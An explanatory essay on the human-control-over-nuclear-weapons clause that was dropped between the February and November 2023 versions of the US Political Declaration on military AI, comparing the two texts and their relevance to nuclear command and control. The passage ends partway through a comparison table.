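# The nuclear clause dropped from the 2023 US Political Declaration on military AI

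## The declaration and how it came about

On 16 February 2023 the US State Department published twelve statements on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), including a call for states to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nine months later other governments endorsed a version with ten measures and no mention of nuclear weapons. The change raises the questions of why the United States dropped the clause and whether the support the document gained was worth the loss of credibility.

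The February text turned out to be a draft. Both it and the November text have the title Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, or the Declaration for short. Endorsing states have publicly declared their support for the November text, which has measures lettered A to J. The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, say the "military AI capabilities" it covers include payroll, recruiting, intelligence analysis and the software that helps commanders make decisions. Steene worked on the text at the Pentagon.

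A political declaration, unlike a treaty, creates no duties in international law. A state usually joins a treaty after its parliament or another domestic body has approved it, and the other parties can then hold the state in breach. A government endorses a political declaration by announcing that it does, and if it later ignores the text, only its reputation suffers. Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration neither changes the legal obligations of endorsing states nor adds new ones. Those states remain bound by the law of armed conflict, as they were before.

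The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take, such as testing systems rigorously and training the people who use them. A closing list says endorsing states "will" carry out these measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about implementation and keep talking to each other. Each government judges for itself what information is appropriate. There are no inspectors, reporting deadlines or complaints procedures.

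### Norms or a treaty

By 2023 governments had spent nine years in Geneva arguing over one military use of AI, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its expert group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, a clear majority of states favoured a binding instrument, but the group had not even agreed on a definition of the weapons. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

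The United States was among the opponents. Its officials hold that the existing law of armed conflict already governs these weapons, and that states need guidance on applying it more than they need new law. In May 2023 the United States and six allies offered the expert group draft articles based on this view, but the group did not adopt them. The US government had also argued in a 2018 white paper, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a ban would sacrifice that benefit. Senior defence officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to build such weapons if its competitors do.

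Non-binding norms of "responsible use" leave armed forces free to develop AI and to adjust as the technology changes. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, called the approach "responsible speed". Such norms can also extend to uses of AI that the Geneva talks did not cover. That breadth matters for the nuclear clause because much of the machinery behind a nuclear decision consists of sensors, networks and software, which a negotiation confined to autonomous weapons would hardly have covered.

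Campaigners for a treaty saw the Declaration as an attempt to prevent one. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Experts at the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, were less critical. In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published on the day of the launch, they described the Declaration as a positive signal but not an adequate response to the risks.

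The accusation that the United States was undermining a treaty is only partly persuasive. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in 2018, and Austria had endorsed the Declaration by 13 November 2023, so a government could support the norms without giving up on a treaty. In the November text, endorsing states also promise to act without prejudice to discussions in other forums. It is harder to tell whether the Declaration drew diplomatic effort away from Geneva, since opponents could have blocked a treaty there anyway under the consensus rule.

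Delegations were sharply divided when the experts met in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). That November, the CCW's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), traced the failure to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

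### The Pentagon policies behind the text

The State Department published the Declaration, but much of the drafting happened at the Pentagon. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote it while on loan from the university as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. But Horowitz himself described a collaboration across the US government in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS. Steene and Jenks also credit staff at the State and Defense Departments, along with allies and partners. Horowitz's office probably drafted the text while the State Department ran the diplomacy.

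Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, described the February text as essentially a restatement of principles from other US policy documents. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, quotes Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, who pointed in particular to the department's ethical principles for AI and its policy on autonomy in weapons as sources.

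The department's five ethical principles, which date from 2020, are responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. Governability concerns the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Some of the principles' wording appears almost unchanged in the Declaration. Under the equity principle, the department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and under measure D of the November text, states should take "proactive steps" to do the same.

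The policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration's launch. Its central rule, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is that designers must build weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government treats "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, and the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The rule doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon by hand, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use it.

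With some exceptions, weapons that choose their own targets must also pass a special review before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Measure C of the Declaration similarly calls for oversight by senior officials.

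The directive does not ban any weapon. Horowitz said the revision was meant to make this clear, since outsiders suspected the department of "building killer robots in the basement" while some insiders believed the directive prohibited such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revised version kept the old ambiguities and made it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) stressed that the Pentagon had kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had long been the centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations.

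Directive 3000.09, however, has little bearing on nuclear decisions. It does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, which would exclude a missile-warning network or a planning tool. The drafters took the nuclear clause from a commitment that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made in 2022.

### February to November 2023

The United States launched the Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. Russia was not invited. Fifty-seven governments, including China's, agreed there on a separate "call to action", a general promise to continue the dialogue on military AI. Joining the call did not mean endorsing the Declaration, which remained solely a US document for months. The nuclear clause drew attention at once. *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons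 use, officials say*, in the Washington Examiner, called it "a cardinal proposal".

The main dates, all in 2023, are these:

- **16 February:** The State Department unveils the February text at The Hague. No other state publicly signs on.
- **30 October:** The *American Journal of International Law* note appears online, with the remark that the United States has still announced no endorsing states.
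- **1 November:** Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for a summit on AI safety, announces that 31 other states have endorsed the Declaration.
- **9 November:** The State Department issues the November text, without the nuclear clause.
- **13 November:** The United States and the endorsing states formally launch the Declaration and begin putting it into practice.

The lack of backing from other countries was an obvious weakness. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, had argued in April that the United States needed to work with allies to turn its text into a real norm. After the launch, US officials were still promoting the text's nuclear clause. Jenkins urged even countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the principle of human control, in remarks that VOA, the US government's broadcaster, carried before the UN disarmament committee's October meeting.

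The text that states endorsed is dated eight days after Harris's announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) for her trip referred to the declaration the United States "made" in February and to 31 nations endorsing "this Declaration", without mentioning a revision. A reader of the February text could easily have concluded that all 31 had accepted its nuclear clause.

### The nuclear vocabulary

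Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites estimates that the US version has about 250 separate systems. These include radars and infrared satellites that detect missile launches, hardened communications satellites and airborne command posts. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and keeping them ready.

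All of this has to meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. The military must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. Nuclear employment means using a nuclear weapon, from the order to its execution.

Governments worry that people who rely too heavily on an AI system's report of an incoming attack could respond to a false alarm with nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* discusses this danger. Governments also fear a gradual loss of effective human control, which would make miscalculation more likely, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) explains.

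The usual terms for human control come from the debate on autonomous weapons. With a human *in the loop*, a system cannot take the decisive step until a person authorises it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, it runs without human involvement once activated. In the nuclear case, a computer might detect missiles and draw up a response. With a human in the loop, nothing would launch until a person gave the order. With a human on the loop, the launch would go ahead unless someone stopped it in time.

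Having a human in the loop is a fairly weak requirement. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a guided missile that flies itself to a target an operator has picked still meets it. The term does not cover how well the operator understood the situation or how long they had to think. Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what it requires in their own operations.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* lists four more countries that have nuclear weapons without that status: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Other states, such as Germany and Japan, are under a "nuclear umbrella", meaning they have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's to deter attack. The United States openly accepts that role. Its 2022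 review of nuclear policy, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, includes deterring nuclear attack on allies and partners in the arsenal's purpose.

Other governments reject nuclear weapons altogether, and many of them have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). States negotiated the treaty through the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto, and adopted it in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which bans its parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from helping anyone else to do so.

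## What the nuclear clause said and where its wording came from

The nuclear clause was the second of the declaration's twelve statements, which are reproduced in full in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Its single sentence concerned "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", in which states should "maintain human control and involvement". The drafters took this wording from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted to an NPT review conference.

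The clause was also the only one of the twelve statements that did not mention AI. It would have applied to any machine that replaced people, including a launch system that followed a few fixed rules. The February text defined artificial intelligence and autonomy, but none of the terms in the clause.

### The clause phrase by phrase

The clause called for both "control" and "involvement." Involvement only means taking part in an action, while control means being able to direct or stop it, so an officer who merely watched a screen would not have satisfied the clause. It set no further standard. An official with one minute to approve a computer's recommendation and no other source of information would be involved and, on paper, in control. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful" human control to exclude cases like this, but the clause did not include that word.

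The next words, "all actions critical to", covered every critical action without exception, but each government would have decided for itself which actions were critical. Sending a launch order to a submarine is plainly critical, but filtering radar signals is harder to classify. Software that removes birds and debris from the radar picture spares operators irrelevant data, but if it also removes a missile, everyone who relies on that picture is misinformed. A government that regarded the filtering as routine could have automated it entirely and still claimed to follow the clause. On any reading, governments could have automated maintenance scheduling and the management of spare parts.

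The most far-reaching word was "informing", which extended the clause beyond the launch order to warning and intelligence. Before a leader can decide, the military has to detect a launch, judge whether it is real, work out who is responsible and set out the possible responses. Nearby passages in two related documents support this reading. In the working paper, the three governments also promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 has a very similar sentence on human control shortly after a passage about the sensors that detect an attack and the time the president would have to deliberate.

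A 1983 false alarm, which the Washington Examiner recalled in its coverage of the launch, shows why people matter at this stage. Soviet systems appeared to detect an American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that they had malfunctioned, and he delayed his report. Petrov's job was to inform the people who would have decided on a nuclear response, so a rule that covered only the final decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with a computer.

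However, human involvement doesn't guarantee good information. NTI (2025), a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks, recorded its science advisers' concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can undermine the information on which people decide. The clause required people to help assemble that information, but not that it be accurate or that they understand how a machine had produced its part of it.

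"Executing" covers what follows the decision, such as authenticating the order, transmitting it and launching the weapon. The clause oddly named the steps before and after the decision but not the act of deciding. The phrase "sovereign decisions" presupposes a government that makes them, and people would still have had control over carrying out a machine's choice, so it would be a poor reading to conclude that a machine was free to choose. But the drafters could have ruled out this very literal reading by adding one verb for the decision itself.

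The word "sovereign" left the decision to the state concerned and let each government set its own rules on who could order a launch. The Nuclear Posture Review names the president, but the clause did not specify who decides. It would therefore have allowed a leader to authorise military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the capital were destroyed, provided the commanders were human.

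The word "employment" excluded building, storing and deploying nuclear weapons. It also excluded guarding them against accidents and unauthorised detonations, which the working paper covers in a separate item. The clause did not apply to AI in conventional forces, although SIPRI warns that AI could make it easier to track mobile missile launchers and so give their owner a reason to use them early in a crisis. But decisions "concerning" employment are a wider category than decisions to launch, and could include decisions to hold back or to stop. The Nuclear Posture Review expressly includes stopping, in a sentence that applies to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

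### A limit on automation, which some reports took for a ban

None of this banned AI from NC3. The clause required human involvement, but it did not forbid machines from being involved too. For example, a warning centre where software flags a possible launch and trained staff check it against other sensors would easily have met the clause.

Some of the first coverage missed the distinction. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that one provision called for "keeping the technology from having any involvement in nuclear weapons employment", and the headline extended this to all of nuclear command and control. The article later drew a narrower inference, that a "significant role" for AI would be too risky. The Washington Examiner was closer to the text when it reported that AI should not *control* the critical actions. In tweets quoted by DefenseScoop,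 Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, praised the statement for ensuring that there would "ALWAYS be positive human control over any nuclear weapons".

Other reporters gave the clause little attention or described it loosely. Corder's Associated Press report from The Hague opened with international cooperation and norms. Das (2023), in *US publishes declaration of responsible use of AI in the military operations*, summed up the subject as "nuclear weapons safety", which is closer to the working paper's separate item on accidents than to the clause. The Washington Times (2023) called the whole document a "proposed arms control agreement", though it quoted the State Department's description of the guidelines as non-binding.

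A real ban would have been a drastic step, because nuclear-armed states have used AI techniques in these systems since the Cold War, as Saltini (2023) found in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*. These are mostly older programs that follow explicit rules and work well when the inputs are predictable. They have little in common with large language models, whose workings are opaque and which Saltini considered too unreliable for such a role in 2023. All five NPT nuclear powers also saw value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. Her study received funding from the State Department's arms control bureau, which released the February text, so the department would have known that these systems already used AI.

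### Forerunners of the clause

The idea of a public American commitment came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission recommended that the United States affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It wanted the next Nuclear Posture Review to include the affirmation and the United States to press Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment.

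The commission admitted that nobody could verify such promises. It argued that a state may automate its nuclear command because it fears that its rivals are doing so, and that mutual statements could ease this fear. It conceded that such statements would not sway a government that trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order. The commission reserved authorisation for humans, but added in a footnote that AI *should* assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, which might eliminate false alarms.

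The UK Ministry of Defence took a similar position in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. It promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The government was evidently leaving room for such use. "Political" control suggests that ministers decide, but the strategy did not list the steps at which people must be present. The ministry also encouraged "other nuclear states" to make a similar commitment.

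The wording of the clause itself first appeared a few weeks later, in paragraph 5(vii) of the 29 July working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paragraph is one item in a list of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the three governments introduced it with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy, we will". They were describing how they already behaved, partly to contrast themselves with Russia. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the three governments condemned its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in the same paper.

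In October the Nuclear Posture Review followed the commission's advice and went further. The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), this was the only mention of a human in the loop in the Pentagon's strategy and policy. For other weapons, the department preferred the flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

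| Document | Whose conduct | What people keep | Which stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | The United States first, then other nuclear-armed states | The power to authorise use | The decision |
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | The United Kingdom: "we will ensure" | "human political control" | Not specified |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | The three governments: "we will maintain" | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing |
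| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The United States: "will maintain" | A human "in the loop" | Informing and executing, for decisions to start or end use |
| February text, 2023 | Everyone: "States should maintain" | "human control and involvement" | Informing and executing |

The similarities between these documents go beyond the clause. The British strategy and the working paper have almost the same sentence about dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons. The working paper and the Nuclear Posture Review share the passage about giving leaders time to gather information. British and American officials were probably working from common drafts. The phrase "informing and executing" may well be American, since US documents continued to use it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House policy that turns the phrase into a prohibition for federal agencies.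 A US report of May 2026, quoted by the Arms Control Association, keeps "informing and executing" but omits "all actions critical to".

There seems to be less agreement elsewhere about human involvement in the informing stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a nuclear launch. That wording does not cover the warning and intelligence that come first. By copying the working paper, the February drafters chose the broader of the available commitments and offered it to every government.

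### From "we will" to "States should"

The drafters changed almost nothing in the borrowed sentence except its beginning. Three nuclear powers had written "we will" about their own forces in the working paper, and the United States replaced this with "States should" in the February text.

"Should" was weaker than "we will" because it expresses a best practice rather than a promise that others can hold the speaker to. The loss was small for the three powers, because their 2022 promise still stood. The clause also omitted the reference to long-standing policy, which would have made no sense for governments that had never had a nuclear policy of this kind.

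The change in which states the clause addressed mattered more. The working paper's title refers to "Nuclear Weapon States", and in a joint statement published by the UK government, the three powers described its contents as practices for such states under the NPT. According to *Nuclear Responsibilities and the NPT* (2025), a study by the British think tank BASIC, the treaty's members assign some responsibilities to everyone, such as upholding the treaty, and special ones to the nuclear-weapon states and other subgroups, including states that take part in nuclear sharing. The February text moved human control over nuclear use from the special category to the general one.

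There was a good argument for addressing the clause to "States" rather than "Nuclear Weapon States". The narrower term would have left out the four nuclear-armed countries that don't have that status under the NPT, while "States" covered all nine. But "States" also covered well over a hundred governments that will never have to make a decision about using nuclear weapons.

A promise to apply the clause would have been empty for a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally. But endorsement also meant promoting the principles to others, so such a country would in practice have promised to tell nuclear-armed states to keep people in control. Many governments would gladly do that, but the wording is odd for that purpose because it describes what "States" in general should do with their own "sovereign decisions."

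A state that hosts American nuclear weapons would have had obligations to consider under the clause. The Nuclear Posture Review refers to US weapons deployed in Europe, to fighter aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and to NATO's burden-sharing arrangements, under which some allies provide aircraft and crews to deliver American bombs. The US president has to authorise their use, but an allied pilot might carry out the order from an allied base, which is surely part of "executing" it. The host would then have had to ask whether the mission software on its aircraft and the systems at its base left people in control. It would also have had to work out whose "sovereign" decision was at stake, because the president releases the weapon but the host's own government commands the pilot, and the clause did not specify which decision it meant.

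Governments that rely on American nuclear protection but host no American nuclear weapons are less directly involved in their use. For most of them, endorsing the clause would have meant approving a limit on American forces that the United States had already accepted in 2022. But the word "informing" could still have brought their own systems within the clause. If an ally's radars or satellites supply data to American early warning, and an AI system processes the data before it leaves the country, that processing might count as an action critical to informing the president's decision. Such a government could reasonably have asked for clarification before endorsing the clause.

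Parties to the TPNW had a different objection, which was more political than legal. They regard any use of nuclear weapons as unacceptable, whether a person or a machine decides on it, and a clause about how states should make "sovereign decisions" to use such weapons could look like acceptance that states are entitled to make them. A party might also have worried about the treaty's ban on assisting nuclear activities, though it is hard to see how a non-binding call for human control would help anyone use a nuclear weapon.

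This obstacle could have been overcome. *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), a paper by Austria and 16 other states for the same NPT conference, named the growing automation of weapons among the factors that could lead to a nuclear detonation. The 17 states, most of them TPNW parties, called for a long list of safety measures, but addressed them to "States possessing nuclear weapons and other relevant States" and added that support for such measures "does not imply support for any possession or use of nuclear weapons". The nuclear clause would have been much easier for these governments to endorse if it had been addressed more narrowly and included a similar disclaimer. The February version had no such disclaimer, so they would have had to add one themselves.

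## What changed in the text, and what still applies to nuclear systems

Of the twelve statements in the February text, only the nuclear clause has no counterpart in the revised version. Ten have counterparts among measures A to J, and the drafters moved one more to the closing commitments. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, says the revision "consolidates" the twelve principles into ten, but the drafters did not merge any of them.

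The same letter can refer to different paragraphs in the two versions. SIPRI cites the nuclear clause as paragraph B of the February text, while paragraph B of the November text is about legal reviews. The table follows the order of the February text, as reproduced by Inside Unmanned Systems, and compares it with the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the November *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

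| February text | November text | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews and similar steps | B | Reworded | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps". A new sentence encourages states to use AI to protect civilians. |
| 2. Human control over nuclear employment | None | Deleted | Nothing replaced it. |
| 3. Senior oversight of high-consequence AI | C | Reworded | The word "all" went. Officials should now oversee "effectively and appropriately". |
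| 4. Principles for responsible military AI | A | Moved to the top, reworded | Armed forces adopt "these principles". States need not publish their own. |
| 5. Appropriate care by personnel | E | Reworded | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" went. |
| 6. Unintended bias | D | Reworded | "Deliberate" steps became "proactive" steps. |
| 7. Auditable methods and data | F | Reworded | Methods and data should also be transparent, but only to a state's own defence personnel. |
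| 8. Training | G | Reworded | Training should also reduce automation bias. |
| 9. Well-defined uses | H | Kept | Nothing. |
| 10. Testing and monitoring | I | Kept, with small edits | Monitoring became one possible way to check systems that go on learning. |
| 11. Detecting and stopping unintended behaviour | J | Reworded | The ability to switch a system off became an example of a safeguard. |
| 12. Continued discussions | Closing commitments | Moved | "Should" became "will". A sentence on exports went. |
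| Closing promises to apply, publicise and promote the text | Closing commitments | Kept and extended | States also promise "appropriate information" on implementation. |

Some of these edits matter less than they seem to. In using "proactive", the drafters may simply have chosen wording that most of the likely endorsers had already accepted. Steene and Jenks point out that measure D closely resembles a NATO principle, which also contains the phrase "proactive steps". Depp gave the word more weight, taking it as a sign that states should deal with bias before it shows itself.

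Depp also welcomed the addition of transparency as a stronger commitment. It is stronger within a defence ministry, because staff should now be able to understand how developers built a system as well as inspect the records. But the February text did not specify who should be able to audit systems, whereas measure F limits auditing to "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend to open the systems to outsiders.

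The new mention of automation bias is a more substantial change. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. None of the twelve February statements mentioned it, although it is one of the main worries about AI in nuclear warning systems.

### The other statement about human decisions

The revised declaration dropped another reference to people besides the nuclear clause. The February statement on appropriate care included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the development, deployment and use of military AI. Measure E repeats the rest of the sentence almost word for word but omits that phrase.

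Reporters had treated the phrase as important in February. Nextgov's *State Department Proposes International Principles for Responsible Military AI* (2023) called sound human judgment one of two "pillars" of the guidelines, alongside a formal chain of command. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* quoted it too, but complained that the text did not specify how much human oversight AI weapons needed. Its reporter saw this as a step back from an earlier statement by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, that there should always be "humans in the loop". Yet neither Depp nor Kahn mentions the deletion when they go through the changes.

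The November measures therefore omit both February statements that explicitly called for human control or judgment. The preamble still places military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control", and under measure G trained personnel should make "appropriate context-informed judgments". But the preamble is not one of the measures, and the judgments in G are about how to use an AI system. An officer could soundly judge that a system is fit to run unattended and then leave it unsupervised.

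The deleted phrase called for "appropriate" human judgment, which is a flexible standard. A state could have argued that very little human judgment was appropriate for a particular system, but it would have had to make that argument. The deletion changes nothing for American weapons designers, because Directive 3000.09 still contains the phrase. Other endorsing states may have no such directive, and they never promised to apply this standard.

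### The promise to keep talking

Depp wrongly says that the November text "completely abandoned" a commitment to continue discussing the practices and to spread them to others. He saw no harm in this, since any government committed enough to sign would do both anyway. The commitment is missing from the lettered list, which may have misled him, but it appears further down, where the endorsing states promise to "pursue continued discussions" among themselves, promote effective implementation, and engage the rest of the international community.

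If anything, the commitment to pursue discussions became firmer, changing from "should" in February to "will" in November. The November version omits a request that states discuss how the practices would apply to their exports of military AI.

Both versions also let the endorsing states add to the text. In the November version, they promised to "refine these measures or establish additional measures" as they see fit, so they could have restored a nuclear clause without starting a new negotiation. That would have required regular meetings. The process produced a plenary meeting and working groups, but Just Security reports that it stopped when the US administration changed in 2025.

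### Whether the November text covers nuclear forces at all

The declaration still applies to nuclear weapons, even though the only sentence about them was deleted. Its measures cover "military AI capabilities", with no exception for nuclear forces. The US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote describes norms that apply across military domains, regardless of a system's function or the "scope of potential effects". Kahn found "no carve-outs or exclusions", and in its 13 November announcement the US State Department referred to "the full range of AI applications".

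The fact sheet is an American explanation that other governments did not endorse. But the declaration's own text, including its definition of AI, supports the broad reading. The last example of what AI can do was "taking action" in February, as *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records, and "generating recommendations" in November. The November definition thus clearly covers a program that only advises commanders. Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service also lists the fusion of surveillance data among military AI capabilities, and missile warning consists largely of such fusion.

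The nuclear clause still reached further than anything in the November text in two ways. It covered simple automation, whereas under the November text the owner of a launch device that followed a few fixed rules could argue that the device wasn't AI. The clause also applied to every critical action, whether or not a military system was involved. This included the work of a civilian intelligence agency or of software in a president's own office, and it is doubtful whether those count as *military* AI capabilities.

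Under measure B, states should take steps to ensure that they use military AI consistently with international law, in particular international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. SIPRI quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as finding it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in compliance with that law. A government that agreed could not approve an AI system for nuclear targeting under measure B. Governments that keep nuclear weapons evidently do not agree, so the measure is unlikely to restrain them.

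SIPRI considers many, if not most, of the general measures on military AI relevant to nuclear forces, but expects them to be hard to apply. Secrecy is a large part of the problem. Data audits would have to stay within each country, or at most between close partners such as the United Kingdom and the United States, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958. Other governments would have to trust that a nuclear-armed state had followed the measures.

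### Oversight, training, testing and safeguards

Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The Declaration does not define the term, but it would be unreasonable to exclude a system that helps decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. The measure therefore covers the warning networks that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

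Steene and Jenks note that measure C refers to development and deployment "but not use", which they assign to measures B, E and G. Officials can therefore satisfy C by approving a system before it enters service, and they need not be present, or even available, when the system reports an attack.

**Training (measure G).** Those who use a system, or approve its use, should understand what it can and cannot do. This applies directly to nuclear warning, where SIPRI is concerned that operators may trust AI too much, or trust it too little and dismiss a real attack. Measure G mentions only over-reliance, but an operator who understood the system well would be better protected against both mistakes.

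The measure covers "personnel who use or approve the use" of AI, which would include the crew of a warning centre and their commanders. It doesn't clearly cover a president or prime minister who receives the system's conclusion in a briefing, even though that leader makes the most consequential decision and has the least time to learn how the system works.

Under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous" across a system's whole life. Steene and Jenks take this to mean that the worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorous the tests should be. By that standard, a nuclear warning system would need the most rigorous tests.

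It would also be among the hardest systems to test. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on simulations, test launches and past false alarms. Kahn warns that AI can work flawlessly in tests and then fail in real conditions. A state could comply fully with measure I and still not know how its system would behave in a real attack. That is a reason to keep people involved even after excellent test results, but measure I does not require their involvement.

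**Safeguards (measure J).** Under the February text, states were to build AI systems that could detect unintended consequences and that people could switch off. In the November text, these abilities are examples of "appropriate safeguards", which gives designers more freedom. The drafters also widened the measure from risks of "serious failures" to failures of any kind. According to Steene and Jenks, it applies to all military AI, not just weapons.

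A safeguard under measure J need not involve a person. Steene and Jenks give the example of automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a human monitor could. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023). He argues that safeguards are necessarily meant for situations in which human control is "restricted or absent", and welcomes this as a move away from the "hollow notion" of human control. If he is right, measure J is no substitute for the nuclear clause, because it deals with what should happen when nobody is in control, a situation the clause was meant to prevent.

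Nasu also doubts that designers can easily define the "unintended behavior" that should trigger a shutdown. He suggests that poor navigation may be tolerable in a drone, but a failure to tell soldiers from civilians is not. The always/never requirement makes the choice harder for nuclear warning systems. A system that shuts down too readily could leave a country without warning of a real attack, and one that keeps running despite a fault could report an attack that isn't happening. Switching off a warning system is only safe if crews have another source of warning and have practised using it.

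Nasu does see a way for measure J to acquire legal force. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the International Court of Justice found that France had bound itself by its public statements to stop testing in the atmosphere. On this argument, endorsing states might likewise have bound themselves to use safeguards, or their practice might become customary law that also binds Russia and China. This seems a long way off, because the Declaration uses "should" throughout its measures, which Nasu takes as a sign that the states did not mean to create obligations.

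### An example: missile warning

Suppose a nuclear-armed state connects an AI tool to its early-warning satellites and radars. The tool classifies each signal as a missile attack, a harmless space launch or a sensor fault, and gives a confidence level. It then recommends a response, such as waiting for more data, moving the leader to safety or launching nuclear weapons before the incoming missiles arrive.

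Parts of this are already official policy in the United States. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces. The strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This does not imply that the Pentagon plans to let AI recommend a nuclear launch.

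For this tool, the two texts compare as follows:

| What the state should do | February text | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Have senior officials oversee development and deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Train users to understand the tool's limits | Yes | Yes, and to reduce automation bias |
| Test it rigorously throughout its life | Yes | Yes |
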